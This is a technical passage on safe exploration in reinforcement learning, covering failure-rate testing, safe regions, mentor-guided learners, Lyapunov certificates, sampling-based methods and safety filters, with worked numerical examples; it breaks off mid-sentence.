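An engineer might reply that a learner can acquire the missing knowledge by testing. Suppose a policy has run $n$ independent trials without a failure. A failure rate $r$ is compatible with this record, at 95 per cent confidence, as long as the chance of such a clean run is at least 5 per cent:

$$(1-r)^n \ge 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \lesssim \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

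| Trials without failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that a policy fails at most once in 10,000 trials, the learner needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. If each trial takes ten minutes, that is 208 days of continuous operation. Even a policy that fails only once in 100,000 trials has just a 74 per cent chance of passing this test.

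During the first ten trials, the test record cannot rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent, so any confidence that those trials are safe must come from another source. The count of trials also restarts whenever the learner changes its policy, unless the designer has some reason to think the new policy is about as safe as the old one. The results apply only to the conditions tested, so thirty thousand flights in calm air are little evidence of safety in a storm.

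### A safe region and smooth dynamics

The simplest useful knowledge is a *safe starting region*, a set of states and actions that the designer already knows to be recoverable. For the pump, this is the normal setting. The learner can collect data there without danger, but this does not show whether the high setting is also recoverable.

A designer can easily draw such a region wrongly by leaving a variable out of the state, such as a helicopter's rate of descent. García and Fernández therefore call a policy safe only if following it from any known state always leads to other known states that are not failures. The distance between the region and the nearest failure matters too. In their simulated pole-balancing task, the initial region extended close to the angles at which the pole counted as fallen. In the high-risk runs, 126 of 243 failures came in the first third of training, before the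 learner had moved its region away from those angles.

To leave the region safely, the learner must be able to infer something about what it has not tried from what it has. Designers usually assume that the dynamics are *smooth*, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Suppose the pump has a dial instead of two settings and bursts at 100 bar. At notch 4, the gauge shows 60 bar. If the designer knows that one notch never adds more than 10 bar, then notch 7 can produce at most 90 bar, and the learner can try it. If it measures 75 bar there, it can go on to notch 9, which can produce at most 95 bar. The assumption breaks the deadlock because worlds A and B can no longer look the same right up to the burst. Algorithms that enlarge a safe region step by step rely on this assumption.

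This argument holds only if each notch adds at most 10 bar. If each notch adds 25 bar, even a learner that moves one notch at a time will burst the pump. It measures 85 bar at notch 5, concludes that notch 6 can produce at most 95, and gets 110. The learner could have noticed at notch 5 that the pressure had just risen by more than 10 bar, but it would have no such warning if the earlier rises had stayed within the limit and the pressure then jumped at notch 6.

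Smoothness also depends on how the designer measures similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a system that compares only their sizes will wrongly treat the two cases as alike. They also point out that people learn from mild failures, as when someone who has had serious food poisoning becomes more careful with food. Their theory does not cover such learning, which in a machine would require a known link between mild failures and fatal ones.

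### Logged data

Records of earlier operation show what happened when someone else took the risk. A learner could tell world A from world B by using a log from another pump that had run at the high setting. But logs usually come from careful operators, so they contain few of the actions whose effects the learner most needs to know. If nobody ever used the high setting, the log fits both worlds equally well.

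Even a large log of safe behaviour may not be enough to reproduce that behaviour. García and Fernández recorded 100 flights by a safe controller of their simulated helicopter, which gave 600,000 pairs of states and actions. They had a program find the recorded state nearest to the current one and copy the action the controller had taken there. This program crashed the helicopter continually. Its actions differed slightly from the controller's, and the differences added up until the helicopter reached states that the controller had never visited and for which the log contained nothing useful.

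García and Fernández avoided the crashes by collecting the data differently. Their program flew the helicopter but handed control back to the safe controller whenever the current state was too far from every stored case. It then stored the controller's response as a new case. This method needed fewer than 50,000 cases. In two of their other tasks, parking a car and running a simulated company, copying the full log worked about as well. A log's usefulness therefore depends on how quickly small errors grow, which depends on the unknown dynamics.

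### A baseline policy

The safe controller in these experiments is an example of a *baseline policy*, one that already performs the task safely but not well. Once the program can imitate it, García and Fernández's method improves on it in three steps:

1. In each state, the learner looks up the nearest stored case. If the distance is below a threshold $\theta$, the state counts as known. Otherwise it counts as risky, and the baseline policy takes over until the learner is back in a known state.
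2. In a known state, the learner takes the stored action plus some random noise. The standard deviation of this noise, $\sigma$, is the *risk parameter*. With $\sigma = 0$ the learner only imitates, while larger values take it further from what it knows.
3. After an episode, the learner considers changing its stored cases only if the total reward came within 5 per cent of the best so far. It replaces a stored action only if the new one turned out better than expected.

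In the car-parking task, the baseline policy took a long way round an obstacle to reach the garage. Over 500 attempts, a learner with $\sigma = 0.0009$ had no collisions but improved only slightly. With $\sigma = 0.09$ it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and scored a total of about 3,053 points, compared with roughly 2,375 for the baseline, but it had 79 collisions on average. With $\sigma = 0.9$ it collided far more often and scored less. The better route lay outside the area that the baseline policy had shown to be safe, and the learner had collisions while finding it.

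The right value of $\sigma$ depends on the task. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too high. That works in a simulator, but on a machine that cannot survive a crash, the designer would learn that $\sigma$ was too high by destroying the machine.

The baseline can also stop being safe when conditions change. The imitated parking policy had no collisions when the random disturbance to the steering had a standard deviation of 0.1. When García and Fernández raised this to 0.3, the same policy kept hitting the wall, even with no exploration ($\sigma = 0$). If the threshold $\theta$ is too large, the learner also treats unfamiliar states as known and does not use the baseline. Even when the learner correctly detects an unfamiliar state, it has already entered that state, and the baseline may not be able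 to recover from there.

### A mentor who can be asked

A designer can let the learner ask a *mentor*, such as a human pilot, what to do, instead of giving the learner all its knowledge in advance. Cohen and colleagues built such a learner, called Mentee. Mentee lets the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn a lot from the result, and otherwise follows its own best estimate. Over time it asks less often, and its expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

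Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. It let the mentor choose on about 7 per cent of its steps. But only Mentee's exploration is safe by design. The researchers acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while following its own estimate if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

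Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how to avoid catastrophe on every step. At each of $T$ steps, the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs. The learner never observes these payoffs. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

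$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $y_t$ the learner's action. As the planned length of the run grows, the total regret should approach zero, and so should the share of steps on which the learner asks.

To transfer advice from one input to another, the learner assumes *local generalization*, meaning that using the mentor's action for a similar input $x'$ on input $x$ changes the payoff by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Plaut and colleagues proved that this form of smoothness is not enough to avoid catastrophe if the learner asks for help on a vanishing share of steps. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

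Their proof splits the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section is useless in the next. Take a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$. A wrong action then risks a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. A learner that asks 1,000 times sees the correct action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess and is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving the run is about

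$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-11.25},$$

or 1 in 77,000.

The learner can succeed if it also knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the answer, which limits how often it makes mistakes. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action, which limits the harm of each mistake. Together, the two rules bring the regret and the share of steps on which it asks toward zero as runs get longer.

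A helicopter that never takes off avoids crashing but is useless, so a learner must do more than survive. In a 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to total reward in environments where actions have permanent effects. They compared the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state but acts independently, so a learner that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven loses reward on every later step. The learner can fall short of the mentor by reaching worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues showed that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both losses small. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the learner could eventually ask about every one.

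The theorem shows that safe learning is possible under these assumptions, but it does not yet give a practical method. Apart from constants and logarithms, it bounds both the lost reward and the number of questions by

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of values that describe a state. The simulated helicopter has 12. Ignoring the constants, the bound then allows questions on 59 per cent of steps in a run of a million, and the share drops to 10 per cent only for a run of $10^{26}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of initial data could reduce this greatly. The algorithm also has to measure the similarity of states perfectly, which they compare to the unsolved problem of detecting every unfamiliar situation.

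The mentor can be wrong too. The learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, so if the mentor crashes once a year, the learner may crash about that often. The mentor must also answer before the learner acts, which is feasible for many decisions in a chemical plant but not for each control input in a helicopter. Human overseers who block dangerous actions have the same time limit.

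### Accepting a small risk

Some researchers would call the search for certainty misguided. García and Fernández, citing Moldovan and Abbeel among others, hold that no learner can avoid every accident while exploring unknown dynamics. A learner forbidden to take any risk can only repeat what it knows, and even that is not perfectly safe, because parts wear out and the wind changes. On this view, stating a small acceptable risk is more honest than promising zero failures.

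This is a good reason to reject a literal target of zero, but the learner still needs prior knowledge. Suppose the pump's owner accepts a 1 per cent chance of a burst. Without further information, the learner can try the high setting with a probability of only 1 per cent, so in world A it misses the gain 99 times out of 100. If sound evidence puts the chance of world B at 1 per cent, the same tolerance allows the learner to try the high setting with certainty, and it gets the gain with a probability of 99 per cent.

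If the owner accepts a 1 per cent risk over a training run of 30,000 trials, each trial may carry a risk of only about 1 in 3 million. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take around 9 million trials without a failure, so the owner has to derive it from knowledge of the machine.

Plaut and colleagues also accept some risk in effect, since they compare the learner with a mentor instead of with perfection. For high-stakes uses, they want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that it may be better not to use the system if no such mentor exists.

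## Learning the dynamics from inside a safe region

A learner with a safe starting region and smooth dynamics can begin to collect data, but it still has to decide which untried actions are safe. An action that causes no immediate failure may still be unsafe, because it can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable.

### Stopping distance when the grip is unknown

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a broken-down lorry 50 metres ahead. It has not hit anything, and it cannot hit anything in the next second. Whether it can still stop depends on its brakes. A car at speed $v$ that slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

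$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} .$$

At 5 m/s² the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it stops 10 metres short of the lorry. But suppose the learner does not know how well the tyres grip, only that the braking rate lies between 3 and 7 m/s². The stopping distance could then be anywhere from 29 to 67 metres. At the lowest rate the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s, even if it brakes immediately. The learner must therefore plan for 67 metres until it has data that narrow the range.

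The learner can collect the data where poor grip does no harm. On an empty road, a car that brakes hard from 5 m/s stops within about 4 metres even in the worst case. If such tests show that the car decelerates at between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², and the grip is the same at higher speeds, the car can stop from 20 m/s within about 44 metres. With 40 metres of clear road, the learner could previously drive at up to 15.5 m/s and can now drive at up to 19 m/s.

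A state is *recoverable* if some policy can avoid failure from there forever. A learner that does not know the dynamics can treat a state as recoverable only if a single policy avoids failure from that state under every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$, the set of all dynamics still compatible with its data and prior knowledge. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 50 metres from the lorry, its state is recoverable if its brakes can manage 5 m/s², but the learner cannot treat it as recoverable while 3 m/s² remains possible.

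Yang and colleagues turn this requirement about the endless future into one about single steps. They define a *feasible zone* as a set of state-action pairs in which every state respects the safety limits and every next state possible under the uncertain model also has at least one action in the zone. A learner can therefore stay in the zone indefinitely by taking only actions from it.

### The common loop

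Most methods that enlarge a safe region while learning follow roughly the same steps:

1. The designer supplies a region known to be recoverable and a policy that keeps the system inside it.
2. The learner fits a model of the dynamics to its data, with an error bound for every state and action.
3. It works out the worst outcome of each possible trial under any model within the error bounds, and rejects the trial if the system might not recover.
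4. Among the remaining trials, it chooses one whose outcome it is least sure of.
5. It carries out the trial and updates the model, which shrinks the error bounds.
6. It recalculates the region with the smaller bounds and returns to step 3, until no permitted trial would teach it much.

The test in step 3 resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return to its starting state, but it must hold for every plausible model rather than on average across them.

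*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) applies this loop to systems with random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent air. The learner needs only one control plan known to be safe. It estimates how each plan moves the system, how likely the system is to stay safe, and how likely it is to end where someone can reset it. It runs a plan only if cautious estimates of both probabilities are high enough. The learner stops when its largest remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen threshold.

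Their safety limit applies to each moment separately, so small risks of a brief breach can add up over a run, as they did over the steps of a helicopter flight. For permanent failures, the limit at the last moment bounds the risk over the whole run, because a drone that crashes early is still wrecked at the end.

### Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

Many later methods build on the work of Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They divide the dynamics $f$ into a model from physics, which the designer supplies, and an unknown error, which the learner estimates using a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical method that estimates a function from noisy measurements and gives a standard deviation for the estimate at every point. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance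 from them. If $\mu_n(x,a)$ is the predicted next state after $n$ measurements and $\sigma_n(x,a)$ the standard deviation, the method assumes

$$\lVert f(x,a) - \mu_n(x,a)\rVert \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,a)$$

for all states $x$, actions $a$ and numbers of measurements $n$ together, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The factor $\beta_n$ sets how cautious the bound is.

An earlier experiment shows why the physics model is not enough by itself. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) used a simulated *inverted pendulum*, a rod that a motor must balance upright. With the wrong mass and friction, the physics model classified as safe some states from which the pendulum would fall. Learning with the Gaussian process started within 5 degrees of upright and produced a safe region that excluded those states.

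To certify a region, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function* $v$, which assigns each state a height, as if the states lay on the inside of a bowl with the goal at the bottom. The height is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The region contains all states up to some height $c$. If every step under the policy leads from a state in the region to a lower one, the system never leaves the region and eventually reaches the goal. For a mechanical system, energy is often a suitable height.

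Because the learner does not know the next state exactly, it uses the greatest height that the error bound allows:

$$u_n(x,a) = v\big(\mu_n(x,a)\big) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,a),$$

where $L_v$ is the steepest slope of $v$. The program checks on a grid of states that this worst-case height is lower than the present one, by a margin large enough to cover the states between grid points.

In this simplified example, a pendulum's tilt describes its state completely, and its height $v$ equals the tilt. The rows below stand for a much finer grid.

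| Tilt now | Predicted next tilt | Worst case at first | Worst case after more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 4° | 4.5° | 4.2° |
| 10° | 8.5° | 9.5° | 8.8° |
| 15° | 13.5° | 16.5° | 14.3° |
| 20° | 21° | 26° | 22° |

At first the learner can certify tilts of up to 10 degrees as safe. Its policy would probably bring the pendulum back from 15 degrees, but the error bound is too wide for the learner to be sure. Measurements near 10 degrees narrow that bound enough to extend the safe region to 15. This policy cannot hold the pendulum at 20 degrees, so more data won't extend the region that far unless the learner finds a better policy.

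The learner can depart from the policy while it collects data. From 5 degrees, it can try a push that increases the tilt, as long as the worst-case result is still within the certified 10 degrees. The policy then brings the pendulum back, so it also serves as the backup policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues choose the permitted trial whose outcome has the widest range of possible heights.

The learner also improves the policy, using an update that penalizes states where the worst-case height does not fall enough. Safety does not depend on getting this penalty right, because the program calculates the new policy's certified region before collecting more data and can return to the previous policy if the region has shrunk.

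Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to stop it from falling once it leaned past a certain angle. The physics model used too low a mass and left out friction, so the first policy pushed too weakly and was safe only close to upright. After 50 measurements, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better, and the region certified as safe was far larger but still inside the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

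Berkenkamp and colleagues used a less cautious bound in the experiment than the theory requires, fixing $\beta_n$ at 2 because the theoretical value made learning too slow. For a single normally distributed estimate, the true value lies within two standard deviations about 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 independent checks, about 45 true values would lie outside that range. Errors at neighbouring states are closely related, so the real risk is much smaller, but the overall guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ no longer applies. The absence of falls is therefore a result from one simulated system, and the theorem doesn't ensure it for others.

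### How far the region can grow

A better model allows a larger region, and a larger region provides data for a better model. Yang and colleagues studied where this process stops. Their uncertain model lists every next state that might follow each state and action, and their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps:

1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model by working backwards from the failures. A pair drops out if some possible next state leaves the learner with no safe action.
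2. It collects data throughout the zone and shortens the lists. Inside the zone, only the observed next state remains. Outside it, the program deletes any next state that would require the dynamics to change faster than a known limit $L$.

The zone never shrinks between rounds, and the process ends when neither step changes anything. Yang and colleagues also prove that once the zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if data from inside it rule out some outcomes outside it. Such growth therefore requires some assumption like smoothness, as one would expect from the example of the pump with two settings.

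They ran the algorithm on three simulated tasks, where it never broke a safety limit, and compared the result with the largest zone that a learner with perfect knowledge of the dynamics could find.

| Task | Rounds until growth stopped | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the position and speed of an object on a line within limits | 8 | 100% |
| Keeping a pendulum within limits | 14 | 52.05% |
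| Steering a vehicle round an obstacle | 10 | 95.78% |

The pendulum learner missed nearly half of the zone. Yang and colleagues say this may be because data from inside the zone doesn't contain enough information about the rest, or because their program failed to delete some outcomes it could have ruled out. The program uses a simplified test because they know of no fast algorithm for the exact one.

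Small changes in the prior knowledge had large effects. In the first task, the true value of $L$ is about 1.73. When the researchers set it at 1.90, the learner still found the whole zone, but at 2.00 it stopped after two rounds, having found 1.08 per cent of it. The coarse grid probably explains part of this jump. States and actions are whole numbers, so neighbouring state-action pairs can be 1 apart. For such pairs, a limit of 2.00 allows next states that are 2 apart, which a limit of 1.90 rules out. By default, the researchers also gave the learner the true dynamics within a distance of 2 from rest at the start. When they reduced that distance to 1, it found 0.44 per cent of the zone.

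Brogat-Motte and colleagues observe that a designer who doesn't know how smooth a system is can assume that it is less smooth than it probably is, which keeps the learner safe but may slow exploration. Yang and colleagues found in their tests that this can also stop exploration almost completely. They suggest starting with too high a value of $L$ and lowering it gradually until the zone is large enough to be useful, without going below the true value, but the designer doesn't know the true value.

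### Testing a policy on a sample of possible dynamics

A program cannot simulate a policy under every plausible set of dynamics when there are infinitely many. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the full set with $M$ random samples $f^1,\dots,f^M$. Before each episode, the learner looks for the policy that earns the most under its best estimate of the dynamics, $\mu_n$, while keeping the average cost within a tightened limit in every sample:

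$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M .$$

For a car with unknown handling, this is like simulating the same driver in 30 cars with different grip and steering. If the driver causes too much damage in even one of them, the learner rejects the policy. As real data arrive, the program adjusts any sample that falls outside the error bounds, so the samples become more alike and allow less cautious policies.

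To encourage exploration, Vignola and colleagues require each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet it any longer, there is little left to learn, and exploration ends. Many other methods instead add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states, and the designer has to tune the size of that bonus.

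The safety guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the true dynamics everywhere. The allowance $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. If each sample is close with probability $q$, then $M$ samples all miss with probability $(1-q)^M$. Vignola and colleagues use a lower bound for $q$,

$$q \ge e^{-k(B^2/2+\varphi)},$$

where $k$ is the number of values that describe the state, $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the prior model, and $\varphi$ grows as the designer demands a closer match. Even with $\varphi = 0$, the most favourable case, and $B = 2$, this bound calls for about 160 samples to be 95 per cent sure of a close match when $k = 2$. For the 12 values of the simulated helicopter, it calls for about 80 billion. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

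The experiments used 30 samples in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The learner stayed within its limits in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limits in both tasks. The main tests used a faster sampling method that the theorems do not cover. With one of the other sampling methods, which drew new samples for each episode, the learner slightly exceeded the limit on the cart task.

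Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled racing car, which had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The program chose the car's controls 60 times a second. They limited the energy the car could lose in collisions, but allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but mediocre policy first recorded 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving. The learner then drove 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. On average, it earned more reward than the first policy and stayed within the collision limit throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction caused more collision damage.

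The car experiment shows that the idea works on hardware, but without the theoretical guarantee. Because of delays in the controls and cameras, the learner needed 45 numbers to describe the situation, too many for a Gaussian process to handle easily. The experiment used five neural networks instead, and nothing ensures that one of them is close to the true dynamics. The limit also applies only to average cost, and someone has to return the car to the start after each episode.

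### Whether the caution lasts

In their first few trials, such learners are too cautious to be useful. A car that always left 67 metres when it needed 40 would drive slowly for no good reason, and a helicopter that guarded against every conceivable gust might never do more than hover. Several theorems show that, under their assumptions, the learner does not have to stay that cautious.

Berkenkamp and colleagues compare their learner with an imaginary one that can predict the effect of every action inside its safe region to within a small error $\varepsilon$. They prove that after a finite number of measurements, the real learner can safely explore at least as much as the imaginary one. Vignola and colleagues prove a similar result for reward. When exploration ends, the final policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that keeps a small margin from the limit and was reachable by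 safe steps. In both theorems, halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples the data required.

Both results assume that the learner can repeatedly return to useful starting states. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets. Its learner operates continuously, as a drone in the air has to, and plans a short distance ahead at every step. Each plan has to keep the system within its limits and end in a known safe set under every plausible model of the dynamics. The plan also has to, under at least one of these models, pass through a state where the learner's predictions are very uncertain.

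The true dynamics may take the drone somewhere other than where the plan predicted, but the learner gains information either way. If the drone roughly follows the plan, it collects the planned measurements, and if it doesn't, the difference shows that the predicted dynamics were wrong. The drone does not have to fly back to the safe set after each experiment, as long as it always could. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner stays safe throughout and comes close to the best achievable performance in finite time. For one common kind of Gaussian process, they also show that no method could need substantially less data in the worst case.

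Experiments give some idea of how much caution slows learning or reduces reward. In the pendulum task, Vignola and colleagues found a good policy sooner than ActSafe, an earlier method that spends its first few episodes only on exploration. When they used more than five neural networks on a simulated cart, the learner kept a larger distance from its limit and earned slightly less reward. This loss is small compared with the average-prediction version's failure to stay within its limits. But the learner had good prior knowledge in these tasks. Caution can limit learning much more without it, as when Yang and colleagues used a poor value of $L$ and found only 1 per cent of the zone.

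### Where the guarantees fail

**Wrong error bounds.** If the designer assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the learner will calculate that 50 metres is enough to stop from 20 m/s. If the true rate on wet leaves is 3 m/s², the certificate is wrong from the start and the car will hit the lorry. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can be wrong about the next state and still be safe, provided that its worst case is at least as bad as what really happens. They also describe how to estimate $L$ by recording the steepest changes in many random samples and extrapolating to the steepest possible change. But, as with the pump's dial, data from inside the region may not show that the dynamics change faster further out.

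A learner may be unable to reach a better safe region by expanding the one it starts in. For example, a turbine shaft may run smoothly below 2,000 revolutions per minute and above 3,000, but shake itself apart if it stays at speeds in between. A learner that raises the speed step by step, and has to show that each new speed is safe to hold, will stop at 2,000 even if the machine works best at 3,500. This is consistent with the near-optimality theorems, because Vignola and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues compare their learners only with policies connected to the starting policies by an unbroken path of safe ones. The turbine learner could get past the gap only if someone who already knew the upper range was safe started it there, or told it how to pass quickly through the dangerous speeds.

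**Computation in high dimensions.** Berkenkamp and colleagues check their certificate on a grid of states. With only ten values for each of the helicopter's 12 state variables, the grid has $10^{12}$ points, and certifying a single policy at a million checks per second takes more than 11 days. The running time of Yang and colleagues' algorithm can grow even faster, with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. In a task with two state variables and one action, halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many pairs and can multiply the running time by more than 500. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid around difficult states, which would help. Gaussian processes also take about eight times as long to process twice as many measurements. Neural networks avoid much of this computation, but using them currently means giving up the safety guarantee.

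**Changing dynamics.** The theorems assume that the dynamics stay the same, so an error bound that was once valid remains valid. Berkenkamp and colleagues, Vignola and colleagues, and Prajapat and colleagues all combine their old and new bounds and keep only the values that satisfy all of them. This is efficient on a dry road because no measurement is wasted. But suppose the car has established that it brakes at 4.5 m/s² or more, and then rain lowers the rate to 3 m/s². The learner still leaves 44 metres when it now needs 67. Its next measurement will contradict the old bounds, but it may make that measurement while braking for the lorry. If the car can detect rain, the designer can include road wetness in the state, so that dry-road data no longer count as evidence about wet roads. If the car cannot detect a change, such as slow brake wear, the bounds have to widen as the data age, and the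 designer has to know in advance how quickly the brakes can deteriorate.

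## Checking and replacing dangerous actions

Certifying a whole safe region takes too much computation on a machine with many state variables. A *safety filter* avoids this by checking only the action that the learner is about to take:

1. The learner proposes an action, using any algorithm and any kind of exploration.
2. A separate component estimates how dangerous the action would be in the current state.
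3. If the estimate is low enough, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the filter alters the action, draws another one, or hands control to a backup policy.

The limit on motor current in the joystick robot was a filter with a single hand-written rule. On most machines nobody can write down every such rule, so the filter has to learn which actions are dangerous. The reinforcement learner can then safely start with a completely random policy only if the filter's danger estimates are right.

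### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a filter for machines such as the cooling system of a data centre, where sensors constantly measure the quantities that must stay within limits. They call such a measurement a *safety signal*. If $c$ is the current reading of a temperature, for example, they approximate the next reading by

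$$c' \approx c + g(s)\cdot a ,$$

where $g(s)$ is the *sensitivity*, the amount by which one unit of each control raises the signal in state $s$. A small neural network learns the sensitivity from records of single steps. It doesn't matter who chose the actions in those records or why, so a plant's old logs can serve.

If the learner proposes action $a_p$ and the limit is $C$, the filter looks for the nearest action that keeps the predicted reading within the limit:

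$$\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a-a_p\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c+g\cdot a\le C .$$

A proposal that already meets the limit passes unchanged. Otherwise the shortest way back to the permitted actions runs along the direction of $g$, so the solution has the form $a^* = a_p-\lambda g$. Substituting this into $c+g\cdot a = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{c+g\cdot a_p-C}{g\cdot g}\right).$$

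Suppose the signal is at 0.7, the limit is 1.0, the learned sensitivity is 0.5 and the learner proposes an action of 1.0. The predicted reading is 1.2, which is 0.2 above the limit. Then $\lambda = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8$, and the filter cuts the action to $1.0-0.8\times0.5=0.6$, which lowers the predicted reading to the limit of 1.0.

With two controls, the filter reduces the one with more influence by a larger amount. If the sensitivities are 0.4 and 0.2 and the learner proposes 1.0 for both, the filter reduces the first to 0.4 and the second to 0.7. The calculation takes only a few arithmetic operations per step. The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. This is usually true for a robot avoiding walls, since one wall is normally the closest.

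The filter can permit unsafe actions if its model is wrong. If the true sensitivity in the first example is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the reduced action of 0.6 raises the signal to 1.18. This is lower than the 1.5 it would have reached without a filter, but still above the limit. The largest safe action would have been 0.375. A designer can allow for such errors by giving the filter a stricter limit. With a limit of 0.88, the filter would permit an action of only 0.36, and the signal would reach 0.99, which is within the original limit. But the designer needs to know how wrong the sensitivity might be to choose the stricter limit, and the safety layer does not calculate an error bound.

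Momentum causes another kind of error. The formula predicts that the signal won't change when the action is zero, but a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting towards the wall. Dalal and colleagues handle this with slack as well, so that the filter starts to correct actions some distance before the real limit. They restrict their claim to systems where a correction over one or a few steps is enough to prevent a breach. A fast car needs far more steps than that. Its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so slack that is just enough at one speed is only a quarter of what it needs at twice that speed.

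### Results against reward shaping

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, a ball had to follow a moving target while staying inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or an arena. The episode ended if the ball or spaceship broke its constraint. They trained the agents with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

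For comparison, they trained DDPG with penalties near the boundaries, a form of *reward shaping*. They tried six widths for the penalty zone. With every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a breach, and no width was best across the tasks. With the safety layer, there were no breaches in any of the ten runs of each task. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks DDPG learned a good policy only with the layer. The ship earned a reward only at the target, and without the layer it usually hit a wall before reaching it.

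The count of zero comes from evaluation episodes, which alternated with training episodes. It also starts after pre-training, in which the system took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task to provide data for the sensitivity network. Each pre-training episode ended at a time limit or at the first breach, so the filter learned partly from breaches that the count leaves out.

Dalal and colleagues justify this by comparison with industrial plants, where a cautious controller takes over when a reading gets too close to its limit. They therefore treat a breach in pre-training as a takeover that does no damage. The comparison is reasonable for a data centre that already has such a controller, but pre-training a helicopter without one could mean up to 1,000 wrecks.

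When the system repeated one random action throughout each pre-training episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network predicted the signal more accurately, but the safety layer unexpectedly worked less well. Low average prediction error is therefore not enough to show that a filter is safe.

### Safety critics and their upward bias

A filter can look further ahead if it estimates the probability of eventual failure instead of the next sensor reading. A *safety critic*, $Q_C(s,a)$, is a neural network that estimates how likely the learner is to eventually fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. It learns much as Q-learning does, from a signal that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A car's critic can therefore learn that accelerating towards a lorry is dangerous even when the lorry is 50 metres away.

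In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues deliberately train such a critic to overestimate danger. A filter can accept dangerous actions even if the critic's estimates are right on average. Suppose ten untried actions each carry a 10 per cent risk, and the critic's estimates range from 2 to 18 per cent. A filter that accepts anything below 5 per cent will accept only actions whose risk the critic has underestimated by more than half.

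They create the bias by adding a term to the critic's training objective:

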